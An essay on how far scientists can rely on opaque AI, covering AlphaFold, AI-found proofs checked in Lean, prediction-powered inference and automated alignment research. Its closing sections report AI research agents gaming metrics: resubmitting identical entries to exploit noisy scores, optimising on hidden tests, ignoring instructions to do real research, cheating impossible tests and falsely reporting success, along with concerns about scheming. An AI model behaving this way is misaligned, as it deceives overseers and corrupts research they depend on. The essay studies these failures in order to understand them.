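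They start with networks trained in a 2021 study to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The areas highlighted as important to the networks' output included the markers that label a patient's left and right. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the highlighting was a faithful explanation. But the markers had nothing to do with disease. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

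In that case, testing at another hospital exposed the fault. Oh and Jin then suppose that sick patients lie on the table differently from healthy ones everywhere anyone can test. A network that relies on posture and one that relies on signs of disease would make identical predictions, so more data of the same kind could never distinguish them. Somebody would have to deliberately break the connection between posture and disease, for example by finding a ward that puts every patient in the same position. Even a model that relies on nothing spurious and is right about every possible case might reach its answers through a process unlike the one in nature.

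One reply is to build known causes into a model, so that a faithful explanation of the model would also describe the world. Oh and Jin agree that it might, but point out that the designers would then have supplied that knowledge themselves. They accept that explanations of models can suggest hypotheses, provided that scientists test them with outside theory or experiments. They also do not disagree with reliabilists about prediction.

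AlphaFold 2 has accurately predicted the shapes of proteins that bind a zinc ion. A chemist would need to mention the zinc to explain such a shape, but a faithful explanation of AlphaFold 2's calculation would have to leave it out.

### Who answers for an opaque tool?

Scientists also depend on one another, and some philosophers think this changes what they may rely on. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) starts from the widely held view that members of a large research team must trust one another to be careful and honest, because no member can check everything the others do. This trust is moral, and people can place it only in someone who can take responsibility. When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they trust the people who built it and do understand it.

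Koskinen argues that this arrangement fails with opaque AI because nobody understands the system fully enough to take informed responsibility for it, so scientists depend on it blindly. Her example is a small, brightly coloured printed patch that makes image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster, for reasons that are not entirely clear. A scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but might miss a subtler mistake. She agrees with Duede that opacity is harmless when a model only suggests ideas. She thinks Durán and Formanek describe scientific practice well, but objects that they treat trust and reliance as the same thing.

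Jakob Ortmann replies in *Of opaque oracles* that relying on an opaque system requires evidence that it is reliable, but not trust in it. Trustworthy researchers must test the system properly, which they can do without understanding everything it has learned. Ortmann's example is AlphaFold 2.

The history of CASP supports Ortmann. When the assessors first judged group 427's predictions, they didn't know who had made them, so they can't have been trusting DeepMind. They did have to trust the organisers to have kept the answers secret. Responsibility had moved from the tool's maker to the organisers, who could be held accountable for any leak.

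Part of Koskinen's worry remains because, as she points out, instruments have value judgements built into them, such as which risks are acceptable, and a test of accuracy doesn't settle who should answer for those judgements. Duede (2022) agrees that scientists' reliance on deep learning is something new, and argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that it differs from both their reliance on instruments and their trust in experts.

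Ratti treats human control over such tools as a matter of degree. Scientists have more control when they can better establish that a tool meets their field's standards and better trace how it reaches its results. A psychiatrist who chooses the thickness of the brain's cortex as an input to a model can explain that choice to colleagues. If the model constructs its own inputs from raw scans, its results are much harder to trace.

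### The AlphaFold trilemma

Ortmann's answer concerns when scientists may rely on a prediction. It leaves open whether they thereby know that the prediction is true. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, by the philosopher Daria Zakharova, sets out three claims that look plausible separately but can't all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
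3. Scientific knowledge can't be something that no human knows or has any way of accessing.

For the first claim, Zakharova points out that scientists use AlphaFold's predictions much as they use measured structures, and that science has accepted untested predictions before. In 1846 astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet, before anyone had identified Neptune. For the second, she notes that the astronomers had a theory. She thinks a good success rate isn't enough, since someone who knows that a lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning still doesn't know that it will lose. The third claim seems obvious, because if a sealed box of information fell from the sky, nobody would add its contents to scientific knowledge.

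If AlphaFold's predictions are knowledge, then by the second claim they must follow from some known principle of protein folding, but no human knows one. Zakharova gives up the third claim, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that knowledge belongs to science collectively and need not be in any individual's mind. On this view, something counts as knowledge if it can be stated as a claim, there are ways to filter out errors, and other research uses it. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's hidden principle meets these conditions.

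This solution depends on there being such a principle inside AlphaFold, which Zakharova mostly assumes. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, offer some support. The "no miracles" argument holds that the best explanation of a theory's successful predictions is that the theory is roughly true, and they argue that a version of it applies to systems such as AlphaFold 2. A standard objection is that the argument ignores how rare true theories may be. Suppose that only one network in 100 captures the real principle, that 95% of those that do predict well, and that 5% of the others also predict well. Then a network that predicts well has captured the principle only about 16% of the time:

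(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

Those numbers are invented, but there is also direct evidence about AlphaFold. Feldman and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on damaging mutations, and its predictions changed less than they should have if it had learned how sequence determines shape. It seems to have learned something narrower, which works very well on proteins that evolution has already selected for folding.

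It may be easier to give up the second claim. Zakharova considers a weaker version, in which a prediction can also count as knowledge if it is derived from enough data by methods that filter out errors. She objects that this only restates that AlphaFold is reliable. A computational reliabilist would be content with that and would not need a hidden principle.

Scientists' behaviour is also weaker support for the first claim than Zakharova suggests, because people can find a prediction useful without regarding it as known. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog critical of AI companies' claims, cites a survey by Hill and Stein in which only 6% of structural biologists said they usually or always trusted AlphaFold's results. Other users may be more trusting, since structural biologists are used to checking structures by experiment.

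### Illusions of understanding

Even if scientists are entitled to rely on a model, they may overestimate how much they understand. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) describe three such illusions. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon deeply because a model predicts it well. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. And they may think a tool has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

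Messeri and Crockett argue for the first illusion on the grounds that people confuse knowledge they can access with knowledge they have, and that scientists increasingly treat AI tools as knowledgeable colleagues. They cite several experiments on this confusion. When online participants learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well, they reported understanding it better themselves, even though no one had explained it to them. People who search the internet for explanations overestimate their own knowledge, and so do students who answer test questions with AI assistance.

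This is good evidence that the illusion exists, but it comes from members of the public and students, not from scientists working in their own fields. Hurricane specialists, at least, don't seem to have this illusion. Lowry said that forecasters don't know why DeepMind's model gets a forecast right.

Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that some of these illusions are older than AI and that expertise may protect individual users, but they argue that a whole field can still narrow, because methods that produce results quickly crowd out the others. They compare this to farmers planting a single crop, which is efficient until a disease arrives. They give an example from social science, where questionnaires became more common than measurements of behaviour when online studies became popular, because questionnaires were easier to run online.

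GNoME is a closer example of this narrowing. It could search only for ordered crystals, yet its developers presented the result as a huge expansion of the known stable materials. Chemists who knew disordered compounds from the laboratory noticed that the search had left them out. This fits Messeri and Crockett's advice to have people with different training work on the same problem.

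## Checking AI-generated proofs, code and findings

A weather model issues forecasts every day, and each can soon be checked against the actual weather. A research result is usually a single claim with its own argument or experiment, so success on earlier claims is weaker evidence about the next one. An AI system that has proved a hundred routine lemmas may still make mistakes on a famous conjecture because the conjecture is harder.

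A track record can even mislead. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people announce proofs of that conjecture every year and almost all are wrong. Going by that record, mathematicians should have ignored the proof announced in November 2026, but they accepted it within about a day because they could check it. Other results are much harder to check, and some research, including some AI safety work, concerns outcomes that nobody can safely observe.

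### The Jacobian counterexample

Explicit examples are among the easiest results to check. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which compute new coordinates for a point from its old ones using only addition and multiplication. Each map has a determinant that measures how much it stretches space near a given point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map can then reverse the original map everywhere.

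In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the company's AI model Claude Fable. It sends (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

first = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

second = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains that the determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different points land on (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this for two of them. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term with an x or a y disappears, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), 1 + xy is −1/2, so the first coordinate is

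(−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

and the other two come to zero. No map can reverse this one, because it would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to several places at once.

The counterexample was much harder to find than to check. A determinant for a map of this degree could have 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which must cancel, while a polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find a counterexample. The arithmetic is equally convincing whether or not anyone understands how the AI arrived at the map. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated the day of the announcement, confirmed the arithmetic with Isabelle, a program for checking proofs.

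### The four-colour theorem

Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so no single example can prove them. According to the four-colour theorem, any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, proved it in 1976 using more than a thousand hours of computer time. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. The computer then checked that a map containing any of these can be coloured with four colours if every smaller map can. Therefore, there can't be a smallest map that needs five colours.

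Many mathematicians were uneasy about Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem because nobody could check the computer's part by hand. The rest was hundreds of pages of diagrams and cases that few people read in full, and readers found errors that Appel and Haken had to repair. Another team published a simpler proof in the 1990s, but it too needed a computer.

In 2004 Georges Gonthier put the whole proof of the four colour theorem into a form that the proof-checking program Coq could verify. Buzzard lists this in *The rise of formalism in mathematics* among several milestones that drew "very little reaction" from mathematicians. Most of them had presumably already accepted the theorem. But Gonthier had removed a real weakness, since Appel and Haken had used ordinary software, in which a bug could make a false theorem look true.

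### What Lean guarantees

Lean is now the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A user writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and a few axioms. The kernel checks all proofs the same way, so a result is no less certain if a neural network wrote its proof by a process that nobody understands.

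Until recently, few mathematicians had the time to write formal proofs. Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, in 1998, but turning their proof into a formal one took about 20 years of human work. AI has eliminated most of that work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken 11 days to generate.

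What a kernel can't check is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk". Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Suppose someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem in the proof checker Lean as the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. If someone accidentally required n to be at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof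 that didn't establish the theorem.

A formal proof may also prove something other than the result people care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

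Even an expert may find the statement hard to check. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's main library, Mathlib, doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what that proof proves. Xena reports having met no one who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and considers the success of the proof the best evidence that they are right. This evidence is indirect, but the view is reasonable because a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false.

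The kernel itself may have bugs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that as AI models became good at finding bugs, people discovered several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers within a short time. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner hadn't seen one do so unasked. The usual precaution is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. Durán and Formanek couldn't say where the chain of checks behind a simulation ends, but for a formal proof the chain is short and ends in axioms that mathematicians already rely on, plus some trust in the hardware.

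### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim, made in 1859, that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Because the function encodes the prime numbers, having the zeros on that line limits how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, without a paper. It consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, nearly seven times as much code as Mathlib.

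The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Specification risk was low because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof, which gave some of the protection of a blind test.

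Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original couldn't have interfered.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, separately checked the proof, including its extension to a wider family of functions. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms matter because Lean lets users add their own, so a long proof could assume its conclusion without anyone noticing.

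A person reading one line a second, without sleep, would need more than six months to finish the original proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which would take 21 hours at the same pace. It proves the same statements, and six proof-checking kernels accepted it. A shorter proof is easier to study, but a formal proof of any length records each step without explaining why the argument works.

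Rubinstein has been trying to supply that explanation, with help from three AI systems. The second draft of his guide, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and written in the style of ordinary number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a single inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Mathematicians therefore knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they could fully explain why in their usual terms. By Beisbart's definition the proof is still somewhat opaque, although anyone can inspect every step.

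### Proofs that people have read

Claude had produced a smaller result about the zeta function in August 2026, and people checked it both ways. According to Anthropic, Claude recommended having a human number theorist validate its findings. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, studied the argument to understand it and relate it to earlier work, while a colleague worked with Claude on a Lean version. The paper, Claude (2026), names the AI as its author and states that Furman and Alpöge "take responsibility for its communication". This partly meets Koskinen's objection that nobody understands an opaque system well enough to answer for it, since the two mathematicians don't need to understand the network if they understand the proof it wrote.

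Reading a proof is a less reliable check than running it through Lean's kernel. A sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers from OpenAI's October release, none of which came with Lean code, and mathematicians have always missed errors of this kind in each other's work. But someone who understands a proof can judge whether it is interesting, adapt it to another problem, or notice that a condition is unnecessary, while the kernel can only accept or reject it.

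### Tests and proofs for software

Most programmers check code by testing it, which means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. These tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years. If an AI system wrote the code and could see the tests, it may also have fitted the code to them. Tests that the system hasn't seen guard against this, much as held-out data do for a learned model.

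A formal proof can cover every input. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, describes an example from early 2026 in a talk. A general-purpose AI with no special training in proving theorems converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, and the new version passed the library's tests. The AI then proved the code correct for every possible input (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*).

Code is "correct" here if it meets a formal specification, so specification risk applies to software as well. A natural requirement for a compression program is that unpacking a packed file always restores the original, but a program that never compresses anything also meets it. Programmers could add a requirement that the output be smaller, but no lossless program can shrink every file, so they would have to decide which files must shrink and by how much. Mathematicians had more than a century to settle what the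 Riemann hypothesis says, whereas people who commission software often find out what they wanted only after using it. Testing therefore remains useful even for code with a proof.

### Prediction-powered inference

No proof can establish how common a disease is or whether a crystal exists. Someone has to measure, and measuring is usually slower and more expensive than running a model. Prediction-powered inference, which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many machine predictions with a small number of measurements. For an average, the estimate is

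estimate = average prediction on the unmeasured cases + average of (measurement − prediction) on the measured cases

The first part uses the large set of predictions. The second estimates how far the predictions are off on average, and corrects for it.

Suppose biologists have photographed 10,000 water samples and want to know what share contain a certain alga. A learned model labels 60% of the photographs as containing it. Treating those labels as measurements would give a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, which is far too small because it ignores the model's mistakes. To correct for these, the biologists test 200 more samples, picked at random from the same lakes, in the laboratory. The model's labels for these samples include 14 false positives and 4 false negatives. The correction is therefore (4 − 14) / 200, or −5 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 55%.

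The margin of error depends mainly on how much the model's errors vary. With N predictions and n measurements, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(variance of predictions / N + variance of errors / n)

The margin of error here is 1.96 × √(0.24 / 10,000 + 0.0875 / 200), or about 4.2 points. With the 200 laboratory tests alone, it would have been 6.9 points, and the biologists would have needed about 540 tests to get it down to 4.2. A poor model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. If the model had guessed at random, the margin would have been nearly 10 points, wider than with the laboratory tests alone, so later versions of the method give the predictions less weight when they are less informative.

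The method works even if nobody knows how the model works or assumes that it is accurate. But the measured cases must be a random sample of the cases being studied, and the measurements must be right. The model must not have trained on the measured cases, or its errors will look too small. There must also be enough measurements for the usual statistical approximations to hold.

Random sampling is often the hardest condition to meet. To estimate how many of GNoME's crystals exist in the predicted form, chemists could try to make a few hundred chosen at random, but they could measure only the ones they managed to make, and these are unlikely to be typical. The Protein Data Bank is similarly biased towards proteins that crystallise. The measurements may also be doubtful, as they were in the A-Lab dispute. And the method corrects only the average, so the biologists can't use it to find which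 of the 10,000 photographs the model got wrong.

### Errors in papers by AI research systems

AI systems also write up complete experiments. Most published evidence on how well they do this concerns systems from 2024 and 2025, which were much weaker than today's. Joeran Beel and colleagues evaluated an early one, the AI Scientist from the Japanese company Sakana AI, and reported in February 2025 that 42% of its experiments had failed because of coding errors and that others gave flawed or misleading results. The system also presented well-known techniques as new.

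Later that year Sakana submitted three papers written by an improved version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One of the three scored high enough to be accepted, and Sakana withdrew it, as planned. Sakana's researchers found citation errors in the papers and thought none would have met the standard of the main conference. One workshop acceptance is weak evidence of quality, and reviewers seldom re-run experiments.

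Reviewers may be unable to find the most serious faults by reading the finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), by Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah, examined two open-source research systems for data leakage, badly chosen benchmarks, misused performance measures and selective reporting of the best results, and found several of these problems. They were much easier to detect from the systems' logs and code than from the finished papers. Kapoor and Narayanan had found the same with human authors. Checking the logs and code should be easier with an AI system, because it can save a complete log of everything it tried.

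AI reviewers don't yet solve the problem of checking AI-generated findings either. *BadScientist* (2025) had an AI write papers about experiments that never took place and gave them to AI reviewers. The reviewers often noticed signs of fabrication but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

None of these results gives an error rate for current systems. The three retractions from OpenAI's 722 papers amount to 0.4%, but this is only a minimum, since people have not yet examined many of the papers closely. Specialists could produce a better estimate by carefully checking perhaps 50 papers chosen at random. If an AI reviewer also rated all 722, prediction-powered inference could combine its ratings with the specialists' findings. Such an audit would estimate how many of the papers are wrong, but a mathematician who wanted to use a particular theorem would still have to check it.

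### arXiv's submission cap

Specialists' time is already short. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the repository where many scientists post papers before peer review, nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, whereas the previous doubling took eight years. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, adds that the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month while it works out new rules and improves its moderation.

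AI is one reason submissions have grown, because it has made papers much easier to write, but volunteers still have to screen them. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv has seen more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of researchers splitting one study into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors who submit many poor papers, and says that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

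arXiv's cap limits how many papers people submit, whatever their quality. It may be easy to avoid, since it applies only to the person who submits a paper, and telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects on principle that arXiv has tied the growth of the scientific record to the time its volunteers can spare, when researchers with AI tools can now get from one question to the next in days. That describes the cap fairly, but removing it would only shift the burden from moderators to readers, who would have to find the good papers themselves.

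Formal proof removes much of the work of checking mathematics, but it doesn't make the mathematics any less work to read. Hales mentions a project, launched in September 2026, to translate all known mathematics into formal code. Its founder invites people to imagine the next trillion lines. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, written by more than 700 contributors. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour formalising mathematics on a large scale but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

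Even the checks that people could do now often go undone. In mid-November, Xena noted that nobody had yet run the full set of tests on many of the papers in OpenAI's release. One mathematician who took a week to understand each of the 722 papers would need nearly 14 years to finish. Mathematicians checked the Riemann proof within a day because they had wanted to know the answer since 1859. A correct proof of a theorem that nobody was waiting for may stay unread in a repository, and the next person who needs it may find it easier to ask an AI to prove it again.

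## Overseeing AI research on AI alignment

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Some of it produces proofs and software, which people can check much as they checked the Riemann proof. Much of the rest produces judgements about how AI systems will behave, including systems more capable than any that exist yet, and these judgements are harder to check.

Laboratories want AI to do much of the alignment research because they are short of people and time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, say that the field has far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), worries that if AI greatly speeds up the building of more capable AI, safety work that still depends on slow, scarce humans probably won't be done in time.

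### Work that can be tested and work that can only be argued about

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can check some research by experiment or proof. In the easiest cases, they only have to see whether a number went up. More often, they have to interpret an experiment, but they can test the interpretation's predictions with further experiments. They can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and speculation about the future, where people still disagree after long debate.

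Research counts as conceptual here if no one can yet test its claims, regardless of how deep the ideas are. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it wouldn't count because physicists could test its predictions. In alignment, the finding that training a language model on insecure code can make it misbehave in other ways isn't conceptual either, because researchers showed it by experiment. A list of ways a future system might escape human control is conceptual, at least until someone can test it.

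Carlsmith would start by automating the experimental work, because people have a good record of judging experiments and experiments on AI models run at computer speed. The automated researchers could then do a lot of work on better ways of checking conceptual research. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

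This plan requires that experiments alone can produce an AI good enough at research to help with the conceptual part. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can, but he accepts that deciding whether such an AI is safe is partly a conceptual task, because somebody has to combine several kinds of evidence into one judgement.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic began with a problem that has a single score. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

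gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the student would get 80% if it trained on the correct answers. If the student gets 75% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75, of the gap.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days improving the best known methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, recovered 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method, developed on chat tasks, also recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse.

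When Anthropic tried the best method on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement. This suggests that part of the 0.97 came from exploiting features of two particular small models, though a test of one method with a simple way of scoring doesn't show that the approach fails on large models. Some agents also found ways to score well without doing the task as intended. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

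The next study, published in August, was closer to the work laboratories do on their own products. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Five agents worked on each fault. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score, then repeated this for up to 48 hours.

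For each fault, three to five public benchmarks measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these figures. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on the others. Methods that significantly lowered a model's results on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions were excluded.

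The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. The lowest figure was for sycophancy and the highest was for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people score it. These figures come from the study's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to faults that researchers already know how to measure.

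For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%.

The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents had about 150 attempts at each fault. Taking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If chance moves a method's score by 2 points either way (one standard deviation), the best of 150 runs of an unchanged method will average about 5 points above its true value. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. It is better evidence that agents can search cheaply, since an agent cost about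 $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

The tests on new cases are more convincing. One benchmark for each fault was hidden from the agents, and models trained with their top method did better than the untrained model on all ten. The improvements also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues ran a separate audit with Petri, a tool that acts out conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and the trained models did better on almost every fault. They had not used Petri to choose the methods, so the test was fair. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

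In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Petri supplied the score during this search, so it was no longer an independent check. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

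Opus 4.8 also reviewed the agents' records for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent had re-run the same method hoping for a luckier score. Anthropic thinks the review caught most of the cheating, because this model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. The true share could be higher, particularly since the reviewer was the same model as the agents and may share their blind spots.

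### Higher scores without better research

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, has looked for misbehaviour that a rising score can hide. In its runs, four to six Claude agents usually work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred findings, which are scored on a hidden test and ranked on a leaderboard. Partway through, the team copies an agent's conversation and asks the copy what it is trying to achieve. Another AI rates how well the answer and the agent's behaviour match what the researchers wanted.

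One task was to teach a model to associate concepts such as a colour, an animal and a shape without making the model less coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the transcripts showed that one agent had dropped its own work to copy a rival, and another had stopped using the public test and was optimising directly for the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries to exploit that noise.

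In the worst case, the agents were supposed to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. An AI judge scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents had realised that the judge's scores varied by chance and were resubmitting the same text. When the team told them to do real research, they kept following the original instruction to maximise the score. In a repeat of the run, one agent restarted with no memory of the contest and began collecting new data. It then lost first place on the leaderboard and went back to trying to maximise its score.

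In the team's most successful run, the agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so firmly that later training wouldn't remove it. Their first attempts already got the top score, so they invented harder tests and used them to find a better method. The team thinks the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task because they could no longer improve their score. The same thing happened when the team repeated the run, but the evidence still comes from one task. The blog post was also an odd assignment because it fixed the conclusion in advance, which may have led the agents to think that honest research was not the point.

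### The UK institute's argument

Arcadia's researchers could at least recognise an unchanged blog post, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute are concerned with mistakes that nobody recognises. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to estimate the probability that the next is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. The paper argues that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if the AIs doing the research are not scheming.

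Their argument begins with proxies, measurable things that stand in for what researchers want to know. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI system where it could cause a catastrophe and wait to see whether it does. Instead, researchers test its honesty, look for warning signs inside the network or experiment on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Materials scientists also use a proxy when they rank crystals by calculated energy, but they can then try to make the crystals.

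Somebody must then combine many such results, and their errors may be correlated. AI systems doing the research may make the same mistakes if they share the same training, and human reviewers share biases. Two studies may also depend on the same theory without anyone noticing.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect reviewers to find AI errors harder to spot than human ones. AI systems can produce more work than people have time to read, and some of their mistakes are strange. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Training on human approval makes errors even harder to spot, because it removes only the ones that reviewers notice.

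Suppose an AI's reports contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 50 errors and miss 50. If training then eliminates each kind of error at the same rate that reviewers catch it, 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain. Reviewers find only 9 errors in the new reports, so the AI seems to have improved by more than 80%. But they miss 41, only 18% fewer than before.

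Some evidence suggests that current models make their work look better than it is. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. People could easily catch these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the results are weak evidence about how often a model hides mistakes that people can't catch.

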